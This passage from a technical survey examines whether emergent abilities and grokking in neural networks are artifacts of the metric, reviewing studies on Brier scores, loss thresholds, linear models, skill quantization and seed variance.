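Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some tasks under multiple-choice grade, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better.

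Du and colleagues reply that a falling Brier score doesn't always mean a model has learned something about the task. On four-option questions whose right answers are spread evenly over A, B, C and D, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Neither model uses the question, but the second's score is half the first's. On these questions, an improvement is evidence of ability only once the score falls below 0.75.

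They applied this to the four LaMDA tasks. They infer from the size of the plotted values that Schaeffer and colleagues divided each score by the number of options. A model that gave every option equal probability would then score 0.25 on two tasks, 0.1875 on the third and 0.16 on the fourth, and only the largest model does better. On this reading, the smooth curve shows small models becoming less confident in wrong answers, while the ability still appears only in the largest model. Their inference about the division is a plausible guess. The survey adds that one of the four tasks, on Swahili proverbs, showed no jump under the original metric either.

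A metric can be sharp even if it gives partial credit. The survey cites jumps in French-to-English translation under BLEU, which compares runs of one to four words with a reference translation, as evidence that some abilities are emergent under any metric. But Schaeffer and colleagues list BLEU among the sharp metrics. It takes a geometric mean over the four run lengths, so the score is zero if any length has no matches. Even a perfect three-word translation scores zero because it contains no run of four words. This makes the translation jumps weak evidence for emergence under any metric. The survey also lists jumps under partial credit in modular arithmetic and in a task on chemical elements, and this objection may not apply to those.

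### Producing jumps on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried to create jumps in image networks, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. In one experiment, they trained small convolutional networks of increasing size on handwritten digits, and accuracy rose with size along an ordinary S-shaped curve. When they counted a success only if a network classified every digit in a group correctly, the curve became much more abrupt for groups of six, eight or ten. They got a similar result with transformers that had to classify several handwritten characters in a row.

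"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested networks that compress and reconstruct photographs. As the networks grew, the average reconstruction error fell smoothly, but the share of images with an error below a cutoff rose suddenly for suitable cutoffs.

These experiments show that a metric can create a jump by itself, but not that metrics created the jumps in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues write that language models may have emergent abilities, and that only some of those previously reported seem to be mirages. They also couldn't query several of the models involved, such as PaLM and Gopher.

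### A threshold that continuous metrics keep

Du and colleagues then looked for jumps under continuous metrics in models they trained themselves. In their main experiment, they trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, each on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. They saved a snapshot of each model about every 43 billion tokens, scored it on 12 tests, and plotted the scores against pretraining loss instead of model size.

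Snapshots with the same loss had about the same score, whatever the size of the model. On eight tests, performance improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise. Those four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of grade-school math problems.

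The researchers repeated the analysis of the two exams with the probability of the right answer and with the Brier score, and the turning point remained under both metrics. The Brier score did improve before the loss reached 2.2, but only toward 0.75, the score for giving every answer equal probability.

They propose calling an ability emergent if models with a higher pretraining loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition accounts for the way jumps move between model families. Suppose that, for a fixed amount of training data, the loss of a model with N parameters is L∞ + (N₀/N)^a, where L∞ is the lowest reachable loss and a is positive. An ability that needs a loss below η then appears at

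N = N₀ (η − L∞)^(−1/a)

Training on more data can lower a smaller model's loss to η. Du and colleagues note that LLaMA with 13 billion parameters, trained on more tokens and better-filtered text, beat GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU. The value of 2.2 for η is specific to their text and tokenizer.

Du and colleagues' result is evidence against the claim that a continuous metric always reveals steady improvement. But the curve only bends, because scores climb gradually once the loss is below 2.2. The result therefore supports the unpredictability of emergent abilities more than their sharpness, which Schaeffer and colleagues treat as separate properties. For the math problems, Du and colleagues report only exact match, so it is unclear whether the turning point would also appear under a continuous metric.

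The survey describes another jump that seems to remain when the metric changes. Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed made-up biographies into a large body of web text and found abrupt changes in how well models learned the biographies, both as models grew and as the share of biographies increased. The changes also appeared in the loss on held-out data, a continuous metric.

A score can also stay flat because improvement on some questions cancels out decline on others. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, separated easy from hard questions. As models grow, performance on easy questions rises, falls, then improves steadily, while performance on hard questions falls and then rises. For example, four models of increasing size might score 25%, 35%, 28% and 45% on the easy half of a test and 25%, 15%, 22% and 25% on the hard half.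 Their overall scores would be 25%, 25%, 25% and 35%, so an ability seems to appear in the fourth model. Wu and Lo use the separate curves to predict where the overall score will begin to rise.

### Tasks that need every step to be right

Schaeffer and colleagues treat p^L as a distortion that the metric adds. Boaz Barak, who coauthored the sparse-parity study, argues that it often describes the task itself. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), he compares a model to an athlete learning to jump over a one-meter hurdle. The athlete jumps steadily higher with training, but the probability of clearing the hurdle rises sharply.

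Barak accepts that many abrupt curves become smooth under another metric, but disagrees that all emergent abilities are therefore mirages. A reasoning task may require many steps, and one wrong step can make the final answer wrong. A proof with nine correct steps out of ten is of little use to someone who needs a correct proof, so exact match is the score that matters.

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that if an ability consists of known skills that improve predictably, researchers can forecast it accurately even though its curve looks emergent. But they need to know the skills in advance. If each step is 95% reliable, a 10-step task succeeds 60% of the time and a 40-step task only 13%, so miscounting the steps can make the forecast badly wrong. Barak argues that we often can't break a task into simpler, predictable parts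 before a model has solved it. So even if we could forecast exactly the loss of a model with ten times the compute, we might not know which new tasks it would solve.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adds that researchers may choose smooth metrics in hindsight. They see a jump on the natural metric and then look for another metric under which it vanishes, which doesn't help anyone who had to forecast the jump. Some scores, such as the share of generated programs that pass their tests, may have no straightforward smooth alternative. The paper concedes this even though its plan assumes that general abilities will grow fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, an assumption that a successful argument from metrics would have supported.

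DeepMind bases the assumption on other evidence:

- Broad averages are easier to predict than single tasks. One study that DeepMind cites predicted the average error over 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using 20 times less compute than the model it was predicting.
- On most tasks with reported emergence, the jump is no more than 50 percentage points. DeepMind found only a few cases in which a model went from chance to above 90%, and its two examples, GPT-3 on math word problems and GPT-4 on a test called Hindsight Neglect, both involved roughly ten times more compute.
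- Many curves have only about five points spread over several orders of magnitude. A 2024 study by Ruan and colleagues used more models and accurately predicted abilities that Wei and colleagues had called emergent.

This evidence answers part of Barak's argument because it includes successful forecasts on ordinary metrics. It doesn't help much with a single dangerous or valuable task, since individual scores, as DeepMind acknowledges, are often unpredictable even when averages are predictable. One remedy is to sample many answers to each question. A model that solves a problem on 1% of attempts will probably fail a single try, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries.

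### The dispute in 2026

The largest re-analysis covers openly available models instead of a few flagship series. According to the survey, Sun and Wang (2025) examined 1,186 models on six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They fitted smooth curves of performance against model size, allowing for differences between architectures. None of the 12 benchmarks showed the sharp transition that Wei and colleagues describe. Performance changed gradually and sometimes fell as models grew. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and about 84 billion on the harder ones. Sun and Wang call this pattern gradual emergence.

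Their method makes sharp transitions hard to find. Fitting a smooth curve rounds off a jump, and the leaderboard includes models of the same size trained on very different amounts of text. If Du and colleagues are right that a threshold lies at a certain loss, models will cross it at different sizes, and a plot against size will blur the transition. The re-analysis does show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to when an ability appears.

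Ceilings on performance may be easier to predict. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) used the leaderboard to estimate the highest accuracy that models can reach on each task, then checked the estimates against newer models. The estimates held on all tasks except a set of hard math problems, where several models exceeded them. Many of the newer models derive from base models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, so the check tests prediction over time much more than prediction at larger scale.

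*Agentic Large Language Models*, which presents both sides of the dispute, says the underlying loss follows a predictable power law. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration and say their argument doesn't depend on it. *From Approximation to Emergence* considers a claim of emergence stronger if it holds across different metrics, subsets of questions and prompts, and if researchers can identify a mechanism behind it.

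The demand for a mechanism comes from complexity science. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), by David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, notes that research on language models has used "emergence" both for surprising jumps in accuracy and for abilities that nobody explicitly trained. As the survey explains their view, an ability is emergent only if a simpler description of the network's internal workings predicts the network's behavior without reference to individual weights, so the shape of the accuracy curve doesn't determine whether an ability is emergent. The survey adopts this standard and reports that researchers have not yet applied it to most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

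## Whether a different metric removes grokking

A grokking curve has a delay, which is the time between fitting the training data and generalizing, and a sharpness, which is how fast test performance rises once it starts to. In some simple regression models, only a steady lag remains to be explained when performance is measured by loss instead of accuracy. In modular arithmetic, the delay remains, and a change that is hidden in the accuracy curve is visible in the loss. Sharpness depends more than delay does on the metric and on how researchers draw the time axis.

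### One run, three plots

Davies and colleagues plotted their repeat of the division run in three ways. On a linear axis, test accuracy stays near 1% for a long time and then climbs to 100%. A logarithmic axis gives the rise from 1% to 10% as much height as the rise from 10% to 100%, so the small early bump and dip become visible. The third plot shows test loss, which rises far above its starting value as the network fits the training data and falls only when the network generalizes.

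The delay appears in all three plots. The loss plot also shows that the network's predictions get much worse before they get better, which accuracy can't show. Accuracy can also fail to show improvement. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives the example of a network that raises the right answer's probability from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question. If a wrong answer is always slightly more probable, accuracy stays at zero even though the loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8.

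Test loss can also be misleading, because growing weights alone can raise it. Suppose a network choosing between two answers scores the wrong one higher by 1, which gives a loss of 1.31. Doubling its final-layer weights doubles the gap and raises the loss to 2.13, but the network still picks the same answer. The later fall in test loss is better evidence of a delay, because the network starts getting answers right at the same time.

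### A delay between two parallel curves

In *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) make the strongest case that grokking can be an artifact of the metric. They train a linear model to learn a fixed linear rule from N noiseless examples, each with d random inputs. Regression has no built-in measure of accuracy, so they follow *Omnigrok* and count a prediction as correct if its squared error is below a cutoff ε.

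Some directions in the inputs vary little across the training examples. Errors in those directions barely affect the training loss but count fully on test data, so the test loss stays higher. If λ = d/N is below 1, both losses eventually shrink at nearly the same rate k, with the test loss r times the training loss:

training loss ≈ A e^(−kt) and test loss ≈ r A e^(−kt)

The training loss reaches a level c at time ln(A/c)/k, and the test loss reaches it at time ln(rA/c)/k. Subtracting one from the other gives

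delay = ln(r)/k

The level c cancels out. In this model, r = 1/(1 − √λ)² and k = 4η(1 − √λ)², where η is the learning rate. With 810 inputs, 1,000 examples and η = 0.025, r is 100 and k is 0.001 per step, so the delay is about 4,600 steps. In the table, the count starts when the training loss equals ε.

| Step | Training loss / ε | Test loss / ε | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
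| 0 | 1 | 100 | 68% | 8% |
| 1,386 | 0.25 | 25 | 95% | 16% |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 5 | 100% | 35% |
| 4,605 | 0.01 | 1 | 100% | 68% |
| 5,991 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 100% | 95% |

The accuracy columns look like grokking, but the two losses shrink together, and nothing changes in the model when a loss passes the cutoff. Levi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting is "an artifact of the definition of accuracy" and that the model does not go from memorizing to understanding.

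The lag is real, since the test loss also reaches any given value 4,600 steps after the training loss does. The cutoff adds the appearance of two stages, and it can also make a model look as if it never generalizes. With weight decay and λ = 0.9, the test loss levels off at about 100 times the training loss, so any cutoff well between the two levels gives near-perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy however long training continues.

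Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) made the same point in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, using a single training run on another regression task from *Omnigrok*. Grokking appeared with some cutoffs and not others, while the training and test losses fell together throughout.

Levi and colleagues' argument depends on noiseless labels. They say noise in the training labels would only add a constant to the test loss. That conflicts with the linear theory of double descent, in which the weights fit the noise and test error can rise.

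### How sharp is the rise?

In the table above, test accuracy takes about 5,100 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, which is longer than the delay. The cutoff therefore creates a late rise but not an especially sharp one. Raising λ from 0.81 to 0.90 makes the delay about five times as long, roughly 22,600 steps, and the rise takes almost four times as long.

Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, found the same trade-off by fitting one S-shaped function to both accuracy curves. The function has a midpoint t* and a steepness s. Their measure of delay is

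m = t*(test)/t*(training) − 1

so m is 4 if training accuracy is halfway up at step 1,000 and test accuracy at step 5,000. For sharpness they used the steepest slope of the test curve, both by itself and divided by that of the training curve. Both measures fell as m grew, in the linear model and in a two-layer network that predicted the parity of a few bits. (In the network, they lengthened the delay by adding random bits to the input.)

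The linear result needs checking. Miller and colleagues list values of λ from 1.003 to 1.1, but when λ is above 1 the test loss never falls below 1 − 1/λ, which is far above their cutoff of 10⁻¹⁰. Either they list the ratio inverted or they used the formula outside its range. The result for the network doesn't depend on this.

In the original division run, test accuracy took roughly 900,000 steps to climb, so the rise isn't sharp on a linear axis either. It looks abrupt because Power and colleagues plotted steps on a logarithmic axis, where the last 900,000 steps take up no more room than steps 1 to 10.

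### The same ratio with a real change behind it

A constant ratio between training and test loss doesn't prove that grokking is an artifact of the metric. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a classifier with one weak input, the core feature, that always reveals the label, and many inputs that are pure noise. The weight on the core feature is a product of two trainable numbers, so it grows slowly at first, like the product of two weights that produces a plateau, while the weights on the noise adjust quickly.

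In one of their settings, with 360 noise inputs and 400 examples, the noise alone can fit nearly every training label. Let θ be the share of the core feature that the model has learned. Without weight decay, their formulas give approximately the values below once the noise weights have adjusted.

| θ | Training squared error | Test squared error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 10 | 50% |
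| 0.2 | 0.064 | 6.4 | 53% |
| 0.5 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 63% |
| 0.83 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0.0003 | 0.03 | 100% |

The test error is 100 times the training error in every row, as in the example from Levi and colleagues. But here the model goes from relying on noise to using the feature that determines the label. Its test error is about 1 before training and becomes ten times larger when the model fits the noise. A continuous metric shows the test error rising, staying high and then falling.

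Using accuracy as the metric still affects when the model seems to have succeeded. Weight decay limits how far θ can rise, and Gning and Dohmatob find that the model misses a 95% target if θ stops short of 0.83. With 395 noise inputs instead of 360, the model can learn the core feature almost completely while leftover noise weights hold test accuracy down. Learning the feature and reaching the target are then separate events, so a single accuracy curve doesn't show which one is late.

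### Test loss that rises first

Kumar and colleagues distinguish grokking in accuracy from grokking in loss, where the training loss falls at first and the test loss doesn't. The model of Levi and colleagues shows grokking only in accuracy, because its test loss falls from the start. Levi's group later found a simple model that shows grokking in loss.

Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai (2024), in *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability*, trained a linear classifier on two groups of points that differ slightly along one axis and vary widely along the other d axes. To generalize, the classifier's weight b on the first axis has to grow large compared with its weights S on the noisy axes. Test accuracy depends only on |b|/(σ‖S‖), where σ is the size of the noise relative to the gap between the groups. The next table uses illustrative values.

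| Stage | σ‖S‖ | \|b\| | Test accuracy | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Noise fitted | 5 | 1 | 58% | 1.66 |
| Much later | 5 | 10 | 98% | 0.06 |

Here accuracy only improves, while test loss more than doubles and then falls almost to zero. The effect is strong when λ = d/N is just below 1/2, because the noise almost separates the training examples, so S grows large before it settles and b takes a long time to outgrow it. Above 1/2, the noise alone almost always separates the examples, and the classifier never generalizes fully.

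Once S has settled, the ratio between this model's losses is also constant, but both losses shrink as 1/t instead of exponentially. If the training loss is C/t and the test loss is rC/t, the test loss takes r times as long to reach any given level. In a simplified version with two training points, r is roughly 30 at λ = 0.45 and 80,000 at λ = 0.495. So part of the delay is a lag like the one in linear regression, but a cutoff can't explain why test loss rises first.

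With ordinary gradient descent, accuracy in this model rises from the start, unlike in the division run. Beck and colleagues got accuracy to stay at 50% before rising by using the Adam optimizer and λ = 0.495. They consider the difference superficial.

In modular arithmetic, test loss rises even when training accuracy is already perfect. Power and colleagues saw this with a loss that is sensitive to overconfidence, but *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) reports a similar peak with squared error and plain gradient descent. In those experiments, training loss mostly fell steadily, and test loss peaked just before generalization began. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) describes a full double descent, in which validation loss falls a little, rises, and then drops rapidly to zero.

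Kumar and colleagues also produced grokking on a task measured by loss instead of accuracy. They trained a two-layer network to output the square of one combination of its inputs. In line with their lazy-to-rich account, the test loss fell only after the network changed its initial features, which suit linear functions better than squares. Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant lengthened the delay before the test loss fell, and a small constant removed it. This constant affects how quickly the features change, so the experiment ties the delay to training rather than the metric.

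### Sharp falls in the loss itself

In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) found a sharp rise that a continuous metric doesn't smooth. They used a kernel machine, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training example. In each round, they fitted the training data exactly, measured which input directions most affected the predictions, and rescaled the inputs to emphasize those directions.

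On arithmetic modulo 61, test loss stayed flat for about eight rounds and then fell sharply, as test accuracy rose to 100%. An average over 61 outputs could hide steady progress on the right one, so the researchers also plotted the loss on the correct output alone, which followed the same curve. The training loss was zero in every round, so a fixed ratio between training and test loss can't explain the delay.

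Two other measures did improve gradually. One tracks how close the matrix that rescales the inputs is to a striped pattern suited to modular arithmetic, and the other compares the features with those of the finished model. An ordinary kernel machine learned the task easily when given random matrices with the striped pattern, so the pattern helps with learning and isn't just a by-product. Schaeffer and colleagues' argument therefore holds here only in a weak form, because these two measures improve smoothly but test loss doesn't, and finding them required knowing the solution. Each round also refits the model completely, so eight rounds can't be compared with a number of gradient steps.

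Linear networks can show sudden drops in squared error too. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) deliberately started a three-layer network in a state where it had learned only one of two features, and trained it on 25 examples. Test error stayed flat for about 1,500 epochs and then fell abruptly. In a related experiment with plentiful data, however, a network with random starting weights learned both features in about 10 epochs.

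### Measuring the transition inside the network

Recent studies that track quantities inside the network, as Nanda and colleagues did with their progress measures, disagree on when the transition happens. *Tracing the Path to Grokking* (2025) reports that the share of inactive neurons falls during generalization on modular addition, but *At-Grok Is Not Converged* (2026) reports that the embeddings shrink to fewer effective directions at least 10,000 steps after test accuracy rises. Measuring the network when accuracy jumps would therefore miss much of the change.

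*A Topological Signature of Learning under Noisy Labels* (2026) measured loops in the cloud of points that represents the test inputs. Between memorization and generalization, the total loop measurement fell in ten of twelve transformer runs on modular arithmetic and rose in the other two. The paper compared checkpoints from before and after the transition, so we can't tell whether the change was gradual. It also didn't correct for the overall size of the representations.

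Most researchers still date grokking by when accuracy passes a cutoff, so the length of the delay depends on the cutoff they choose. In the division run, a cutoff just above chance gives a delay about a tenth as long as a cutoff near 100%. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) uses 80% accuracy on a two-choice grammar test as its main cutoff and also reports results for other cutoffs.

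### Which kinds of grokking remain

| Kind of grokking | Test loss after the model fits its training data | Effect of replacing accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noiseless linear regression scored with a cutoff | Falls in step with training loss | Removes the two stages and leaves a steady lag |
| Modular arithmetic in neural networks | Rises or stays high, then falls | Keeps the delay; internal measures smooth the jump |
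| Modular arithmetic in kernel machines | Flat, then falls sharply | Loss keeps both the delay and the jump; feature measures smooth the jump |
| Classification with noise that nearly separates the data | Rises, then falls | Makes the early deterioration easier to see |
| Polynomial regression with slowly changing features | Stays high, then falls | Nothing to replace, since the delay is already in the loss |

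The dispute over MNIST doesn't fit into the table because it is about whether the network learned better features during the delay, not how researchers scored the network.

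## How averaging hides jumps

A smooth curve can be an average of many sudden changes. Schaeffer and colleagues warned that a harsh metric can make steady progress look abrupt, but averaging can have the opposite effect. Average loss, benchmark scores and means over several training runs can all improve steadily while individual examples, questions or runs change in jumps.

### A hundred jumps in one smooth curve

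Suppose a network learns 100 skills, each in one jump from 0% to 100%, at times spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1,000 to 10 million steps. The network then learns 25 skills during each of the four tenfold increases in steps.

| Training steps | Skills learned | Average score | Score on skill 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 25 | 25% | 0% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
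| 1,000,000 | 75 | 75% | 100% |
| 10,000,000 | 100 | 100% | 100% |

The average rises by 25 points per tenfold increase in training, and no single jump moves it by more than one point. The network learns skill 60 near step 250,000 with no visible effect on the average. A jump shows up in the average only if the network learns many skills together, or if one skill affects many test questions. Induction heads help wherever a text repeats itself, which may be why they produce a bump in a language model's loss.

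*Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) finds that step-like learning of single features can add up to any steadily decreasing loss curve, so the shape of the total can't reveal whether there are steps underneath. In its model, feature k switches on at about time

t_k = (1/ζ_k) · ln(1/ε)

where ε is the size of the starting weights and ζ_k sets how fast the network learns the feature. Two features with ζ = 1 and ζ = 0.5 switch on at times 4.6 and 9.2 if ε = 0.01, and at 9.2 and 18.4 if ε = 0.0001. Smaller starting weights spread the steps out, just as they lengthened the plateau in the example of two multiplied weights.

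### Scaling laws from skills learned one at a time

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, use this kind of averaging to explain scaling laws, the regular decline of average loss as a power of model size or training data. They assume that knowledge comes in discrete units, which they call quanta, and that a network has either learned a unit or not. Networks learn the most useful units first, and the share of predictions that need the kth unit follows a power law:

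p_k ∝ k^(−(α+1))

If every unit lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it, a network that has learned the first n units has a loss of

L = L∞ + c · n^(−α)

where L∞ is the loss with every unit learned and c is a constant.

If each unit takes up the same number of parameters, the number of units learned, n, grows in proportion to model size. If a unit needed for half as many predictions takes twice as many steps to learn, the nth unit takes n^(α+1) times as long as the first. With α = 1, a network with 100 times the parameters learns 100 times as many units, which cuts the excess loss (L − L∞) by a factor of 100. Training for 100 times as many steps adds fewer units, reaching only 10 times as many and cutting the excess loss by a factor of 10.

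Each unit therefore produces a jump both during training and as model size increases. With α still equal to 1, unit 50 takes 2,500 times as long to appear in training as unit 1, and in a series of models it first appears in one 50 times as large.

Michaud and colleagues built a dataset with this structure from 500 versions of sparse parity, each with its own three relevant positions out of 100. Some versions came up much more often than others (α = 0.4). In networks with one hidden layer, the loss on each version stayed flat and then dropped, at a different time for each, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. Each version also had an approximate width below which networks didn't learn it. But rare versions took less extra time to learn than the theory assumes, so the average loss fell faster with training than predicted (an exponent of about 0.45 instead of 0.29).

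Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, proved a similar result for a two-layer network learning from a fixed teacher network. The teacher's pth neuron has a strength proportional to p^(−β), and the student learns it in a short window around a time proportional to p^β. With β = 1, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the total loss falls as 1/t with training time t until it reaches a floor proportional to 1/m, where m is the student's width. The proof requires random Gaussian inputs, perpendicular teacher neurons, and an activation function that guarantees a plateau for each neuron. According to *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024), the same derivation works for time, data or parameters, provided that networks learn skills in stages.

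### Single tokens in language models

Michaud and colleagues then examined Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens of held-out text. Across the six smaller models, average loss fell by about 17% for each tenfold increase in size. On some tokens, the loss dropped at a single model size, and they interpret these tokens as depending on one unit. On most tokens, the loss improved at several sizes, which they interpret as dependence on many units.

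That interpretation is hard to refute, because any gradual improvement can be attributed to many small units. Michaud and colleagues call discreteness probably their riskiest assumption and concede that an underlying smooth process might be the simpler explanation. They also had only one run per model size, so the sharp drops could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for sudden changes during training. According to Barez and colleagues, a 2024 study by Chang and colleagues followed a million held-out tokens through five pretraining runs and found sudden changes in loss that recurred at consistent points across runs.

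Their theory also predicts how often a model uses each unit. If the scaling exponent comes from discrete units, a log-log plot of use against rank should have a slope of about −1.08. To estimate the slope, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped together those that would change the weights in similar ways. Many groups reflected a recognizable skill, such as continuing a numbered sequence. Group sizes fell with a slope of −1.24, which matches the prediction within their stated uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is weak support, because the same method gave −1.1 on the parity data, where the true slope was −1.4. That error is almost twice the gap between prediction and measurement in the language model.

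*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) extends the theory but suggests that networks learn the units gradually and in parallel. If so, the smooth average would hide many gradual, overlapping improvements but few real jumps.

### Splitting the loss by example and direction

In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for jumps without deciding in advance which skills to track. They split the loss by example, then split each example's loss further because one prediction can depend on several skills. In 457 + 168 = 625, for example, getting the tens digit requires adding 5 and 6 and carrying 1 from the units.

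For the second split, they treated each change in the weights as movement along many perpendicular directions. They chose directions in which the loss curved most steeply at successive points in training. For one example and one direction,

change in loss ≈ (slope of the example's loss along the direction) × (distance moved) + a correction for curvature

Adding up these changes over training gives each example one curve per direction. They then grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes.

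The method was tested on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The table compares four ways of grouping the output digits.

| What the grouping used | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a breakthrough after average loss had leveled off |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each digit | 51% | 0% |
| Change in that loss | 52% | 0% |
| Change in loss due to single weights | 79% | 2% |
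| Change in loss due to chosen directions | 97% | 36% |

Grouping by ordinary loss separated the digit positions, but it did not separate digits that receive a carry from those that don't. In random sums, nearly half of all hundreds digits receive a carry, so a group with 51% carries is close to chance. Grouping by direction produced a group made up almost entirely of carries.

The last column is weaker evidence of sudden learning than it appears. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the column shows that some changes came late but not how abrupt they were. The plotted curves do show sharp changes along some directions, while the ordinary loss on the same digits is smoother.

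Kangaslahti and colleagues repeated the analysis on a model with 40 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows a sentence's first clause. Again, some groups changed suddenly along a direction while their ordinary loss fell smoothly. The result supports the idea that learning consists partly of discrete events, but the model's predictions on those tokens still improved gradually. The method needs frequent snapshots and a lot of computation, and they have tried it only on small models.

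### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Averaging over training runs can hide jumps too. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting weights and the random order in which it reads its data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds at each size. One task was counting from one number to another, with training sequences up to length 30 and tests at length 60. The other was addition, with training up to length 35 and tests at length 40.

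At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that mostly failed on the longer sequences and one that mostly succeeded. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, apart from a sharper change between two and three layers.

Reporting choices can make such a gradual change look like a jump. Suppose a failed run scores 5%, a successful run scores 95%, and larger models succeed more often.

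| Model | Chance that a run succeeds | Average over many runs | Most common score | Chance that the best of three succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 6% | 5% | 3% |
| B | 5% | 10% | 5% | 14% |
| C | 20% | 23% | 5% | 49% |
| D | 50% | 50% | Either | 88% |
| E | 80% | 77% | 95% | 99% |
| F | 95% | 91% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Someone who trains one model of each size will see only scores of 5% and 95%. In about 72% of such series, every model up to some size scores 5% and every larger one scores 95%, which looks like an emergent ability. The size at which the score jumps can differ between series, so two teams could report different thresholds for the same task. In most of the other series, the score goes up and down.

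Reporting the best of three runs hides failures and makes the jump appear in smaller models. Model C fails four times out of five, but its best of three succeeds about half the time. This may explain part of the jump in addition accuracy that Huang and colleagues found, since they also reported the best of three. Averaging over many runs hides the clusters of scores, so Model D averages 50% even though no run scores 50%.

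Zhao and colleagues checked whether exact match had created the clusters. For each test sequence, they took the loss on the worst-predicted token, then averaged over sequences:

error = average over sequences of (the largest loss on any token)

This measure has no cutoff, but the addition runs still formed two clusters. The failed counting runs were more spread out, so the evidence for that task is less clear.

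Successful addition runs still appeared suddenly once networks had three layers or two attention heads per layer, a threshold that Zhao and colleagues interpret as the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so plotting one run per size can overestimate that minimum.

Average accuracy can also dip because fewer runs succeed. When Zhao and colleagues widened four-layer networks on the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose, much like the dip in model-wise double descent. Among runs that scored above 50%, average accuracy rose throughout, so the dip came from a temporary fall in the share of successful runs.

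### The same clusters in language models

Training large models from hundreds of seeds would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues started from two pretrained Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. In each, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, then continued training on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions. They report 80 resets per mixture, although an appendix gives 20 for the larger model.

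| Model | Share of MMLU in the training mix | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 5% | Near 0% in most runs |
| 0.5 billion | 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| 0.5 billion | Over 20% | About 25% or above in every run |
| 1.5 billion | 10% | About 25% or above in every run |

MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%. A run near 0% hasn't learned to answer in the required format. The clusters therefore mainly separate runs that learned the format from runs that didn't. In the smaller model at 10%, the distribution of MMLU loss across runs also had more than one peak (a statistical test rejected a single peak, p < 0.001), while the distribution of language-modeling loss had one smooth peak.

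The comparison between model sizes is less reliable. The larger model trained for five epochs and the smaller one for two, so extra training may account for some of the difference. Resets of the same model also share its pretrained lower layers, so they may vary less than fresh runs would.

Averages over seeds don't always change gradually. In a third experiment, transformers learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Zhao and colleagues varied the share of other training sentences that favored the correct rule. When this share reached 10%, accuracy on sentences that distinguish the rules, averaged over 80 seeds, jumped from near 0% to about 80%. With the share fixed at 90%, three-layer networks clustered around 70%, while most six-layer networks reached 100% and a few scored 0%.

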